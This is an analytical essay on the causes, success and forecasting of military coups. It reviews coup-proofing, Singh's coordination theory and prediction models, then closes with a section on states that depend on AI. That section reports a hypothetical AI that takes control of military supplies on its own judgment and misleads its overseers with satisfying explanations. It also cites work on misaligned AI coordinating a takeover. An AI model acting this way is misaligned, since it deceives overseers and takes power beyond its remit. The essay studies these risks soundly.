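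A ruler may accept a greater risk of rebellion because rebels are less likely than coup plotters to remove him. In Powell's dissertation, coups account for 75% of the irregular removals of leaders between 1960 and 2005, and civil wars for 10%. Suppose a ruler has a 6% yearly chance of falling to a coup and a 1% chance of falling to rebels. If dividing the army cuts the risk from coups to 4% but doubles the risk from rebels to 2%, his total risk falls from 7% to 6%. His citizens, however, are more likely to experience a civil war.

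This reasoning can also explain why rulers keep their best troops out of the fighting, since troops at the front cannot protect the palace. Powell writes that Mobutu refused to send his separate forces to fight in Shaba or in the war that overthrew him in 1997. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, links such choices to many rulers' ability to stay in office during a long civil war.

The danger of rebellion should therefore depend on how much the ruler fears a coup. A ruler who feels secure can send a strong guard against rebels, but one who fears a coup will keep it at home. Powell's dissertation supports this with a global sample from 1961 to 2008, in which authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they counterbalanced extensively and the risk of a coup was high. So the average effect in *Trading coups for civil war* may overstate the danger for some rulers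 and understate it for others.

### From fear of a coup to defeat and back

These findings suggest a loop. A ruler fears a coup and divides his army, the weakened army loses a war, and the defeat turns officers against him. He then divides the army further. A similar loop could occur with a rebellion instead of a foreign war. Researchers have tested most of the steps, but usually in separate studies of different countries and periods.

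| Step | Direct test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coup risk leads to counterbalancing | Yes | Regimes at higher risk have more rival forces |
| Coup-proofing weakens an army in battle | Yes | Heavier losses relative to the enemy |
| Coup-proofing leads to defeat by another state | Yes | Substantially lower chance of winning |
| Defeat by another state leads to coup attempts | No | Defeated leaders lose office more often, by all routes together |
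| Counterbalancing leads to civil conflict | Yes, in Africa | Higher chance that a conflict begins |
| Civil war leads to coup attempts | Yes | Attempts about 82% more likely |

The missing test matters most for the loop through foreign war, in which coup-proofing helps cause a defeat and the defeat leads to a coup. Powell's dissertation cites a count by Goemans in which 24 of 57 dictators lost office within a year of losing a war, but not all of them fell to coups. Coup-proofing may also protect a ruler after a defeat it helped to cause. Sudduth notes recent studies suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes face little punishment from their armies after losing. Gaddafi stayed in power for 24 years after his defeat in Chad in 1987, until a rebellion with foreign air support overthrew him. Saddam lasted 12 years after his defeat in 1991, until a foreign invasion removed him.

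War may interrupt the loop for a time, since Talmadge and Piplani found that coup risk declines during long wars between states. The danger would then come after the fighting, when officers return to the capital and can argue about who was to blame for a defeat.

There is better evidence for the loop through rebellion, in which counterbalancing makes civil war more likely and civil war makes coup attempts more likely, but a rough calculation suggests that its average effect is small. Going from one organisation to three raises the yearly chance that a conflict begins from 1.1% to 3.2%. If each conflict lasts five years, the country will spend about 14% of its years in conflict instead of 5%. Civil war adds about four percentage points to a 5% yearly risk of a coup attempt, so the extra conflict raises the average yearly risk by only about a third of a percentage point. This would cancel the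 benefit of counterbalancing only if counterbalancing reduced coup attempts by very little.

The calculation combines an African estimate with a global one and assumes that both are causal. It also averages over countries. Weakening the army further could raise the risk of a coup much more in a country already at war with strong rebels, because battlefield losses make coups more likely.

### Weapons, allies and training from abroad

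Rulers can try to make up for a weak army without trusting it more. Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders who have coup-proofed their forces and face foreign threats seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and form alliances. Sudduth reports that their analysis of global data from 1970 to 2001 supports this. Such weapons can deter an invader without a large, well-coordinated army, and an ally can supply the fighting power the ruler has given up. Either would make coup-proofing less likely to lead to defeat.

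A ruler who weakens his army to prevent coups may need allies more, but they may be hard to get because his state has less to offer them. *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies* (2024) finds that coup-proofing can reduce the chance of forming an alliance, depending on the potential partner.

Many governments now cooperate through narrower arrangements called defence cooperation agreements. These treaties between two states cover routine matters such as joint exercises, officer training, arms sales and information exchange. States have signed nearly 2,000 of them since 1980, according to Kinne (2019), in *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)*, while new formal alliances have been rare. In principle, these agreements could discourage coups, because officers who benefit from them may fear that a partner would end its support after a coup. They could also make coups easier by giving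 officers skills and equipment.

Research has not settled whether foreign military training makes coups more or less likely. *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, a dissertation on American assistance, describes the earlier findings as diametrically opposed. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* argues that training gives officers prestige and networks of trust, which help them persuade others to join a coup. One of its examples is Lamin Sanneh, who earned a master's degree at the US National Defense University with American aid and led a failed attempt to overthrow Gambia's president in December 2014. But governments often choose ambitious, well-connected officers to train abroad, and these men might have been more likely than their colleagues to attempt a coup even without the training.

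## What decides whether an attempt succeeds?

About half of all coup attempts succeed. The conditions that lead officers to attempt a coup are mostly poor predictors of whether it will succeed. The strongest predictors are features of the attempt itself, such as the plotters' position in the army and whether they capture the leader. Naunihal Singh's influential explanation is that soldiers join the side they expect to win.

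### Why success needs its own analysis

A measure that protects rulers can raise the recorded success rate of coups by deterring the plots least likely to succeed. Suppose that half of 100 conspiracies have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and that plotters act only if their chance is at least 50%. All of them act, and 70 succeed. A new guard force cuts every plot's chance by ten percentage points, to 80% or 40%. The weaker half give up, and 40 of the other 50 succeed. The guard has prevented 30 successful coups, but the recorded success rate has risen from 70% to 80%. A researcher who studied only the attempts would wrongly conclude that guards help plotters.

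Real success rates vary little between types of government, although attempts are much more common under some than others. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, matched 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023 with the type of regime they targeted. Zhu's counts give these rates:

| Type of government | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personalist (one leader holds power) | 7.7 | 44% |
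| Dominant party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) offers a theoretical model that would explain this pattern. In the model, plotters act as soon as their chance of success reaches the minimum that justifies the risk. If a ruler becomes harder to overthrow, plotters wait longer and attempts become rarer, but those that occur succeed as often as before. The success rate therefore depends on what plotters stand to gain and lose, and is a poor measure of the government's strength.

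Zhu similarly argues that plotters who value success about as much as they fear failure need at least a 50% chance of success, which is close to the actual success rate of 49.9%. But if 50% were the minimum and some plots had better odds, the average success rate would be higher than 50%. The figures match only if nearly all plotters act with odds close to that minimum, as in Capozza's model. Otherwise, many plotters must have accepted worse than even odds or misjudged their chances.

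### Joining the side that will win

Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing and so must guess what they will do (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers fear punishment if they back the losing side, and they do not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Singh uses this reluctance to explain why most coups involve little bloodshed (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*).

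Singh uses a standard game called the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. A version with three army units shows how this applies to a coup. Each unit must join the coup or stay loyal without knowing what the others will do, and the side with at least two units wins. All three would prefer the government to survive. Winning on its side is worth 13 to a unit, winning with the plotters is worth 10, and losing on either side is worth −10 (the numbers are invented). Each unit then faces these payoffs:

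| What the other two units do | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Both join the coup | 10 | −10 |
| One joins and one stays loyal | 10 | 13 |
| Both stay loyal | −10 | 13 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either all three units stay loyal or all three join the coup, and in both cases no unit could do better by changing its choice alone. The coup can therefore succeed even though every unit would have preferred it to fail.

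The outcome depends on what the units expect of one another. If a unit thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining the coup, joining is worth 5 on average and staying loyal 7.25, so it stays loyal. At 60%, joining is worth 6.8 and staying loyal about 4.7, so it joins. The threshold for joining is about 55%, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference for the government, so a mild preference raises it only slightly.

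In Capozza's model, the winners of a coup attempt purge officers who backed the losing side, which gives undecided officers a reason to commit early. A reputation for brutality therefore helps plotters up to a point, beyond which other officers fear the junta too much to join it.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is one of Singh's main examples. The plotters had more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and the top military commanders backed them, according to The Strategy Bridge. But according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them, and the coup collapsed.

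### Does rank matter?

Orbach reports Singh's finding that the higher the leader's rank, the more likely a coup attempt was to succeed. Singh argues that generals can more easily convince other officers that the army has already chosen a side. He divides attempts into three groups. Generals usually lead those from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the army's fighting units, lead those from the middle. Captains, more junior officers and enlisted soldiers lead those from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts in his data, 197 came from the middle or the bottom.

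Albrecht and colleagues found a large gap between elite officers, the political insiders, and combat officers. Their totals and success rates imply these numbers for 1950 to 2017:

| Leaders of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

An overall success rate of about half therefore combines two very different rates. It also does not show the change in who attempts coups. Combat officers led 60% of all attempts, but two-thirds of those since 2000.

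Differences in who leads coups also explain most of the difference in success rates between regions. Combat officers led 66% of attempts in sub-Saharan Africa and 45% in Asia. If each type of officer succeeded at its worldwide rate in both regions, 45% of attempts would succeed in sub-Saharan Africa and 55% in Asia, close to the actual rates of 46% and 56%. A country's poverty or weak institutions could therefore appear to affect success only because they affect which officers rebel. The same may be true of civil war, during which attempts succeed less often.

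It is less clear why elite officers win more often. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Sutton adds that higher rank may simply bring more military power. A general commands far more troops than a captain, but we cannot tell from rank alone whether those troops help by fighting or by convincing others that the coup will win.

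Elite officers may also wait for a better chance of success, because they have more to lose. With the payoffs used earlier for coups in civil war (100 for success and −100 for failure), a general who values his present position at 50 needs a 75% chance of success, while a captain who values his at −40 needs only 30%. If each acts as soon as his chance reaches that threshold, their success rates will be close to those Albrecht and colleagues found, even if they are equally good at winning over other units.

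This probably does not explain the whole gap. Elite officers are a tiny part of any army, but they led 40% of the attempts. If they differed from other officers only in being more cautious, they should have led very few. They probably also have better opportunities, through their authority over other officers or their knowledge of the government.

Which events researchers include also affects the gap. Albrecht and colleagues dropped events when they could not identify the plotters. These were probably more often obscure failures by junior officers, in which case the true success rate of combat officers is even lower.

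### Military strength and popular support

Singh argues that both sides in a coup want to govern the country, not ruin it in a civil war, so a side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. He therefore rejects the older view, associated with Edward Luttwak, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger and more competent side. He also rejects another older view, that a coup is a kind of election in which officers support the side they agree with. Orbach reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

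Singh also argues that public opinion has no effect on whether coups succeed. He spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten attempts in Ghana, and found that officers rarely thought about how civilians would react. Most attempts were over before civilians could organise. Most countries lack continuous opinion polls, so he used economic growth and regime type as proxies for a government's popularity. Attempts were no less likely to succeed against governments he could assume were reasonably popular.

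Selection effects weaken this statistical evidence. Officers may attempt coups against popular governments only when their plots are unusually strong. Those attempts could then succeed as often as attempts against unpopular governments, even though popularity makes any given plot harder to carry out. The interviews avoid this problem, but they cover a single country.

Studying only successful coups creates the opposite error. Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug* finds some civilian support for nearly every successful coup in the past two decades. It does not include failed attempts, so it cannot show that the support helped. Support may also appear only after the plotters have won. Singh points out that opponents of the old government then celebrate, opportunists join them, and the old government's supporters keep quiet. In Mali, 64% of survey respondents were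 satisfied that the coup had succeeded, although most Malians disliked military rule.

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks Singh underestimates the influence of ideology and civilians. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their enemies believed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, and the coup collapsed once it was clear that he had survived. In Japan in February 1936, some senior officers sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters announced their coup on national television, but crowds confronted the soldiers and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

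The three-unit game can fit the Japanese case. If officers find disobeying the emperor so shameful that they would rather lose on his side than win with the rebels, they will stay loyal whatever the others do. Ideology can also affect the outcome by changing what officers expect others to do. A German officer with no loyalty to Hitler could still refuse to join a coup because he expected other soldiers to remain loyal.

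But if ideology, popularity and military strength can all work by changing expectations, almost any outcome can be made to fit Singh's theory. The Strategy Bridge gives an example from his own cases. Singh writes that a 1967 attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what others knew, but it ended when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. This could equally show that loyalty mattered more than expectations. A better test would need evidence of what officers expected before they knew who had won, but such evidence is rare. Interviews years later may partly reflect what the officers learned afterwards.

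### Leader capture and presidential guards

Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested whether capturing the leader also predicts success, using 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017. A leader counted as captured if plotters detained him, even if he later escaped or they killed him, but not if they only surrounded him. With other conditions at their median values, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, compared with 25% for those who did not.

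Capturing the leader could help a coup by convincing other units that the government has lost, which would fit Singh's theory. But a leader may also be captured because his forces have already given up. Matthews recorded whether capture happened at any point in the attempt, so some captures may have resulted from the coup's success. The difference between 84% and 25% therefore probably overstates the effect of capture.

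Matthews also found that plotters were about half as likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard outside the army's chain of command.

| Estimated chance that plotters capture the leader | Without a guard | With a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attempt | 56% | 28% |
| Attempt led by a general | 69% | 39% |

If both of Matthews's findings were entirely causal, a guard would lower the success rate of a typical attempt from about 58% to 42%. But the total number of forces counterbalancing the army had no clear relationship with success once he accounted for capture.

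Two of his cases show why the type of force might matter. In South Vietnam in 1960, the presidential guard protected President Ngo Dinh Diem until loyal divisions reached the capital. In 1975, Bangladesh's president, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, had a militia of about 30,000 but no dedicated guard when army officers killed him at his home.

Matthews's estimates for guards exclude attempts in which the guards took part and those made while the leader was abroad. They therefore measure how well loyal guards protect a leader, but not whether having a guard makes him safer overall. If guards led one in ten attempts against rulers who have them, and always captured the ruler, the overall chance of capture would be about 35% instead of 28%.

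Niger's 2023 coup was an attempt of this kind. President Bazoum had cut his guard from 2,000 men to about 700, according to ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). The guard detained Bazoum in his residence, which was inside the guard's base.

### Estimating attempts and outcomes together

Zhu used the same kind of selection model as Powell's 2012 study to estimate attempts and outcomes together. Military and personalist governments faced more attempts than dominant-party governments, but most of the measured conditions did not significantly predict whether an attempt succeeded. Income per head was an exception, as attempts were less likely to succeed in richer countries.

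Zhu takes the lack of other significant predictors as support for the idea that plotters act only when their chances are good. The same result would also be likely if success depended mainly on factors the model omits, such as who led the attempt. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured causes of attempts and those of success was 0.71, but the estimate was so imprecise that it could easily have arisen by chance.

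These models are most reliable when they include a variable that affects whether officers attempt a coup but not whether the attempt succeeds. Zhu used the number of previous coups. But Singh found that the outcomes of earlier coups help predict whether a new one succeeds, which casts doubt on this choice. If officers judge a plot's chances partly from their country's past coups, the number of previous coups may affect success directly, and the model's correction for selection may be wrong.

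Rank and leader capture are harder to include in such a model, because a year without an attempt has no plotters who could be classified by rank or could capture the leader. Matthews used a two-stage model of attempts and capture as a check, and his main results held in nearly all of his checks. The two-stage model could account for conditions such as a country's income or whether its ruler had a guard, but not for the characteristics of officers who considered a coup and decided against it. To compare those officers with the ones who acted, researchers would need records of the officers in a position to attempt a coup each year, including years when none did.

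## How well do these risk factors predict coups?

Researchers can use measures such as income, recent coups and political instability to identify most of the countries where coups are likely. They are much worse at predicting when a coup will happen, and most of their warnings are false alarms. A model can predict coups well without showing what causes them.

### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

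When researchers fit a model to past coups, they choose the coefficients that best match those coups, so the model also fits patterns that arose by chance. Checking it against the same years therefore doesn't show how well it would predict new coups. A better test is to fit the model to some years and check it against later ones. Even then, the researchers usually know which countries had coups in the later years, and this may influence which risk factors they include. Forecasts made before the event avoid this problem, but few exist.

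### Belkin and Schofer's false alarms

Belkin and Schofer tested four models to see how many of the coups and coup attempts between 1960 and 2000 each would have identified. They counted any country-year with an estimated risk above 8% as a warning. They published only percentages, so the counts below are reconstructions, which assume that every model covered the same 4,250 country-years, about 213 of which had at least one coup or attempt.

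| Model | Warnings | Correct | False | Coup years missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of recent coups | 423 | 75 | 348 | 138 |
| Belkin and Schofer's index | 903 | 118 | 785 | 95 |
| Londregan and Poole's model | 758 | 117 | 641 | 96 |
| Belkin and Schofer's full model | 655 | 142 | 513 | 71 |

The full model, which combines the index with income, region, military rule, unrest and war, gave a warning for two-thirds of the coup years. But 513 of its 655 warnings, or 78%, were false. Belkin and Schofer call this figure the "false positive rate", but most researchers use that term for the share of years without a coup that received a warning, which here is 513 of 4,037, or about 13%. A government deciding how far to trust a warning would need the 78% figure.

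The share of country-years that a model classifies correctly is a poor measure when coups are rare. The full model got 86% right, but someone who never warned of a coup would have got 95% right. Raising the 8% threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more missed coups.

Belkin and Schofer tested the models on the data they had used to fit them, so the results probably overstate how well they would predict new coups. The full model also uses a yearly count of strikes, riots, purges and similar events. If some of these events were responses to coups, the model was partly "predicting" coups from their consequences.

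They also tested the models on first coups, meaning a country's first coup or attempt since 1945, with a warning threshold of 3%. A count of recent coups can't help predict these because it is always zero. The full model's percentages are consistent with it catching 23 of 30 first coups with 139 warnings, 116 of them false, although exactly double these numbers would fit equally well. On the same scale, Londregan and Poole's model caught 22 with 360 warnings, and the index alone caught 14 with 323. A first coup occurred in about 17% of the country-years the full model flagged, compared with about 1.7% of all country-years in the test, but this result rests on very few coups.

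### Forecasts of irregular leadership change

Much of the later forecasting work was done for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. An earlier model associated with the Task Force used four variables to forecast several kinds of political instability, and gave particular weight to partial democracies with factional politics.

*Irregular leadership changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2016) forecasts changes of leader that break a country's laws or conventions. These include successful coups, as well as rebellions and protests that remove a leader, but not failed coups, so a method that forecasts them well may not forecast coup attempts well.

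The method treats some countries as practically immune. It estimates the monthly risk as

probability that the country is at risk × monthly hazard if it is at risk

If a country like Mali has a 90% chance of being at risk and a monthly hazard of 1%, its forecast is 0.9%. A country like Sweden might have the same hazard but only a 1% chance of being at risk, so its forecast would be 0.01%. Slowly changing conditions such as income determine the chance of being at risk, and faster ones such as protests determine the hazard. This resembles Belkin and Schofer's distinction between structural causes and triggers.

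The longer working-paper version, *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), describes how the researchers combined seven such models. They fitted the models to data from March 2001 to December 2009, used the period to April 2012 to weight them, and tested the combination on data from May 2012 to March 2014.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures a model's performance as the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-month with an event than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The combined model scored 0.845 on the data used to fit it and 0.839 on the test period, so it performed almost as well on unseen months.

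A model loosely based on the Task Force's earlier one scored 0.726 on the test period. Its outcome, variables and time unit all differed from the original's, so this score does not measure the Task Force's own accuracy. The adapted model also classified 99.8% of the test months correctly, but a figure that high is easy to reach when events are so rare. The full dataset contained only 45 events, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the research group's blog. Always predicting no event across the 168 countries and 13 years of monthly data would also have been right about 99.8% of the time.

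One of the seven models received 68% of the weight. It was based on repression and resistance within a country and in its neighbours, along with elections and population. A model based on protests, mobile phone use and conflict within the government received 29%, and the other five shared the rest. The weights depend on how distinctive a model's predictions are as well as how accurate, so they don't rank the causes of coups. One of the other five models, based on protests and public arguments between governments and their opponents, scored 0.820 on the test period, slightly better than the 0.814 of the most heavily weighted model, but received less than 1% of the weight.

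A model can also have a high AUC but be unable to predict when coups will happen. Suppose that coups occur in only a third of countries and are equally likely in all of them at all times. A fixed list of those countries would have an AUC of 0.83 without containing any information about timing. Beger similarly points out that models based on wealth and regime type can easily tell that civil war is more likely in Mauritania than in Denmark, but do badly at predicting when one will start in Mauritania.

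### Machine learning and the coups since 2020

Cebotari and colleagues at the IMF used a random forest to predict coups and coup attempts a year ahead. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts country-years by a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers fitted theirs to 55 measures for 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, then tested it on 2020 to 2022, during the recent wave of coups.

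The model scored an AUC of 0.878 on the test years. Of the ten countries that had a coup or coup attempt between 2020 and September 2023, nine (all but Myanmar) were among the 25 with the highest average forecasts for 2020 to 2022. Choosing 25 countries at random would have included one or two of the ten.

The score is uncertain because only about ten country-years in the test period had a coup or coup attempt. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.14. Several of these country-years were also in neighbouring Sahel states with similar problems, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated cases would. Cebotari and colleagues also already knew which countries had had coups when they published in 2024.

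Sixteen of the 25 countries had no coup or attempt in that period. Cebotari and colleagues do not publish forecasts for high-risk countries that have not had a coup, because such forecasts are politically sensitive. Others therefore cannot check whether those countries later had one.

The strongest predictors across the whole period included a young population, a recent coup, low income, weak growth and conflict. The risk associated with past coups fell substantially only after about 23 years without one. Political instability became more important after 2000, while economic instability and weak policies became less important. In LSE's model, predicted risk was about ten percentage points higher if there had been a coup in the previous five years.

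Low income failed Gassebner and colleagues' test, but it is among the best predictors here because much of a global forecast's accuracy comes from separating poor countries from rich ones. Cebotari and colleagues say their model relies more on lasting differences between countries than on short-term pressures.

CoupCast, a machine-learning project that Curtis Bell started at the nonprofit One Earth Future, issued monthly estimates. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime changes. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Powell, now at the University of Kentucky, directs it. Its archived estimates end in August 2021, before most of the recent coups, and its contributors planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, CoupCast had only about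 600 positive examples to learn from, which is very few for machine learning.

### What the forecasts gave before particular coups

Some of the forecasts below were made before the event. Others are retrospective, meaning that researchers later calculated what a model would have predicted from earlier data.

| Event | Type of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, May 2014 | Advance | 9% over six months, fourth of 168 countries |
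| Burkina Faso, September 2015 | Advance | 5.8% for January to June, the highest of any country |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Retrospective | 26th of 161 countries |
| Coups in sub-Saharan Africa, 2020–23 | Retrospective | All the countries in the top 25 of 192 |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Retrospective | Outside the top 25 |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Advance | 28% for a successful coup anywhere in Africa within six months |

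The Thai forecast came from a report for the Political Instability Task Force a month before the coup. Beger revealed it only after the coup because the report was not yet public. Another forecaster, Jay Ulfelder, had put Thailand tenth on his list for 2014. Beger's forecast gave Thailand's leader a 9% chance of falling irregularly in those six months. The coup is consistent with that forecast, since a 9% risk should lead to an event about one time in 11.

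The forecast for early 2015 ranked Burkina Faso as the country most at risk of a coup, but its presidential guard did not seize power until about two and a half months after the forecast period ended. India, which has never had a coup, tied for fourth with Somalia. Yemen was not in the top seven, although Houthi rebels forced its president from the capital early that year.

Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, present Turkey as a success for their method, although it was not among the 20 countries with the highest estimated risk of any coup attempt in 2016. Turkey's estimated risk rose sharply that year, and it ranked 11th for risk of a failed attempt. The coup attempt there that year did fail.

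The figure for Madagascar comes from human forecasters rather than a statistical model. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 69 forecasters put the chance of a successful coup somewhere on the continent at 28%, with no indication that it would be in Madagascar. Africa had successful coups in six of the 11 half-years from January 2020 to June 2025, but in none of the last three. The forecast fell between the 55% chance implied by the whole period and the very low chance implied by the last three half-years.

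### Prediction without causes

A condition can predict coups without causing them. Cebotari and colleagues' strongest predictor was the share of people over 65, which is probably a sign of wealth, health and stability rather than a protection against coups in itself. In LSE's model, stronger judicial constraints on the government were associated with higher coup risk, but this does not show that weakening the courts would protect a ruler.

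A model can also correctly identify a country at high risk of a coup, but for the wrong reason. Cebotari and colleagues found that conflict and political instability contributed most to Niger's high predicted risk. But the July 2023 coup seems to have had more to do with the coup leader's fear of dismissal than with setbacks in the war. Conflict may have made Niger vulnerable, as their model implies, but the forecast cannot show whether the coup would have happened without it.

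Conversely, a real cause may add almost nothing to a forecast if it is rare. Suppose that one country-year in 200 follows a defeat in war, and that defeat triples the risk of a coup from 5% to 15%. Then 10,000 country-years would include about 505 coups, only seven or eight of them after a defeat. A model that ignored defeat would be nearly as accurate as one that included it. The 86 variables in Cebotari and colleagues' study of the years around coups include conflicts and deaths from conflict, but not whether a country won or lost a war, so their model's accuracy is not evidence for or against an effect of defeat.

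Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, discuss how prediction can help research on causes. If adding a proposed cause to a model improves predictions for years not used to build it, the apparent effect of that cause is less likely to be a chance pattern in the old data. But better predictions do not establish that changing the proposed cause would change the risk of a coup.

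### New periods and rich democracies

False alarms become more common as coups become rarer. If *b* is the share of country-years with a coup, *s* the share of those that receive a warning and *f* the share of other years that wrongly receive one, the probability that a warning is correct is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Belkin and Schofer's full model gives warnings for 67% of country-years with a coup attempt and 13% of those without one. Coup attempts occurred in 5% of the country-years in their data, so about 22% of the warnings are correct. In the 2010s, coup attempts occurred in about 1% to 2% of country-years. If the model gave warnings at the same two rates, only about 5% to 10% of them would be correct.

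Forecasters can adjust for a decline in coups, but they cannot know how long it will last. Ward and Beger's models implied about five attempts worldwide in 2017, compared with an average of two to four a year since 2001. They said their figure was probably too high because their data included decades when coups were more common. They suggested the internet might help explain the decline, since governments could use it to rally support and control what people heard. In 2019 The Economist wrote that coups were becoming even rarer, but a new wave began in 2020.

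Checking whether the estimated probabilities are right also takes years. Suppose a forecaster gives ten countries a 10% risk every year for five years, and so would expect five coups on average. If the true risk were only 5%, five or more coups would still occur about one time in ten.

The same condition may predict coups differently in different regions. Cebotari and colleagues found that a weaker current account balance, which broadly measures a country's trade and income from abroad, was associated with higher coup risk in the Middle East and Central Asia but lower risk in sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest that the African result reflects income from oil and other natural resources, which strengthens the balance and makes power more valuable to seize. A model fitted to one region could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect in the other.

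The problem is worst for rich democracies, because they have had so few coups. Belkin and Schofer counted one successful coup and seven failed attempts in Europe between 1960 and 2000, and none in the United States, Canada or Mexico over a combined 123 country-years. Even if the true risk in those three countries were 2.4% a year, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no coups in that period. Their history alone is therefore not enough to tell a very small risk from one of 1% or 2%.

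Forecasters therefore have to rely mostly on what they know about other countries. Ward and Beger's models gave the United States a 2% risk of a coup attempt in 2017, partly because its infant mortality was higher than in other developed countries. At that rate, a country would have a 64% chance of at least one attempt in 50 years. Infant mortality may help separate poor, badly governed countries from rich, well-governed ones, but it is much less clear that a difference in infant mortality between two rich democracies is related to the loyalty of their armies.

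## Which risk factors have counterparts in a state that depends on AI?

Rich democracies have had too few coups to measure their risk directly, and some of them are now putting AI into their administration, intelligence services and armed forces. A state depends on AI if it could not fight a war or manage a crisis without these systems. Most of the known risk factors for coups work through people, such as officers who blame a leader, soldiers who fear death, or units that wait to see who will win. In a state that depends on AI, the factors that work through officers would probably persist, while those that work through ordinary soldiers would weaken as machines replaced those soldiers, and a few might have the opposite effect.

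### How far governments have gone

The United States does not yet appear to depend on AI to this degree, but it has published plans to move in that direction. The US Department of War (2026), the government's current name for the Department of Defense, said in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that it aimed to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of its projects develops AI agents, programs that complete multi-step tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, offers AI models to about three million military and civilian staff.

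By June, more than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). In September, the platform had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures count a clerk who uses AI to look up a travel policy the same as an officer who uses it to plan an attack, so they show how many people use AI but not how much the department depends on it.

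The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is better evidence of reliance. Military staff used its model, Claude, to assess intelligence and plan strikes, according to press accounts in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company's products a supply-chain risk, but military planners kept using them, including in the Middle East, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). Planners who keep using a product that their own department has declared a risk probably cannot replace it quickly. In August a judge voided the government's blacklisting of Anthropic, though a second designation was still before an appeals court (MINT Research, 2026).

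Humans still check all the work of AI agents at Army Cyber Command, according to its leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. On 12 October he described an "agent workforce" that helps to run, defend and attack computer networks, and said the command would give agents more autonomy as they proved themselves (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

AI can change who makes decisions even when people formally remain in charge. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary by Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University, argues that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI is already redistributing authority over decisions. But the United States has not replaced its soldiers with AI, so a coup plotter there would still need people to join or stand aside.

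### People who use AI, and AI that acts on its own

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group using advanced AI. An AI system could also cause great harm, or gain power, without anyone having planned it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that gives an AI system control of military supplies. The system reroutes them according to its own assessment of threats and gives its overseers explanations that satisfy them. Months later, troops at the front run short. The ministry has lost control of its supplies, but nobody has tried to overthrow the government.

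*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with Chile's 1973 coup, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. It suggests that a misaligned AI agent, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could one day coordinate something similar remotely. The comparison is reasonable for secrecy and speed, but it gives no reason to think the causes would be alike, since Chile's officers had their own political aims and grievances.

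A human coup and an AI takeover can overlap. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that plotters could unknowingly use a misaligned AI system to seize power, then lose it to that system.

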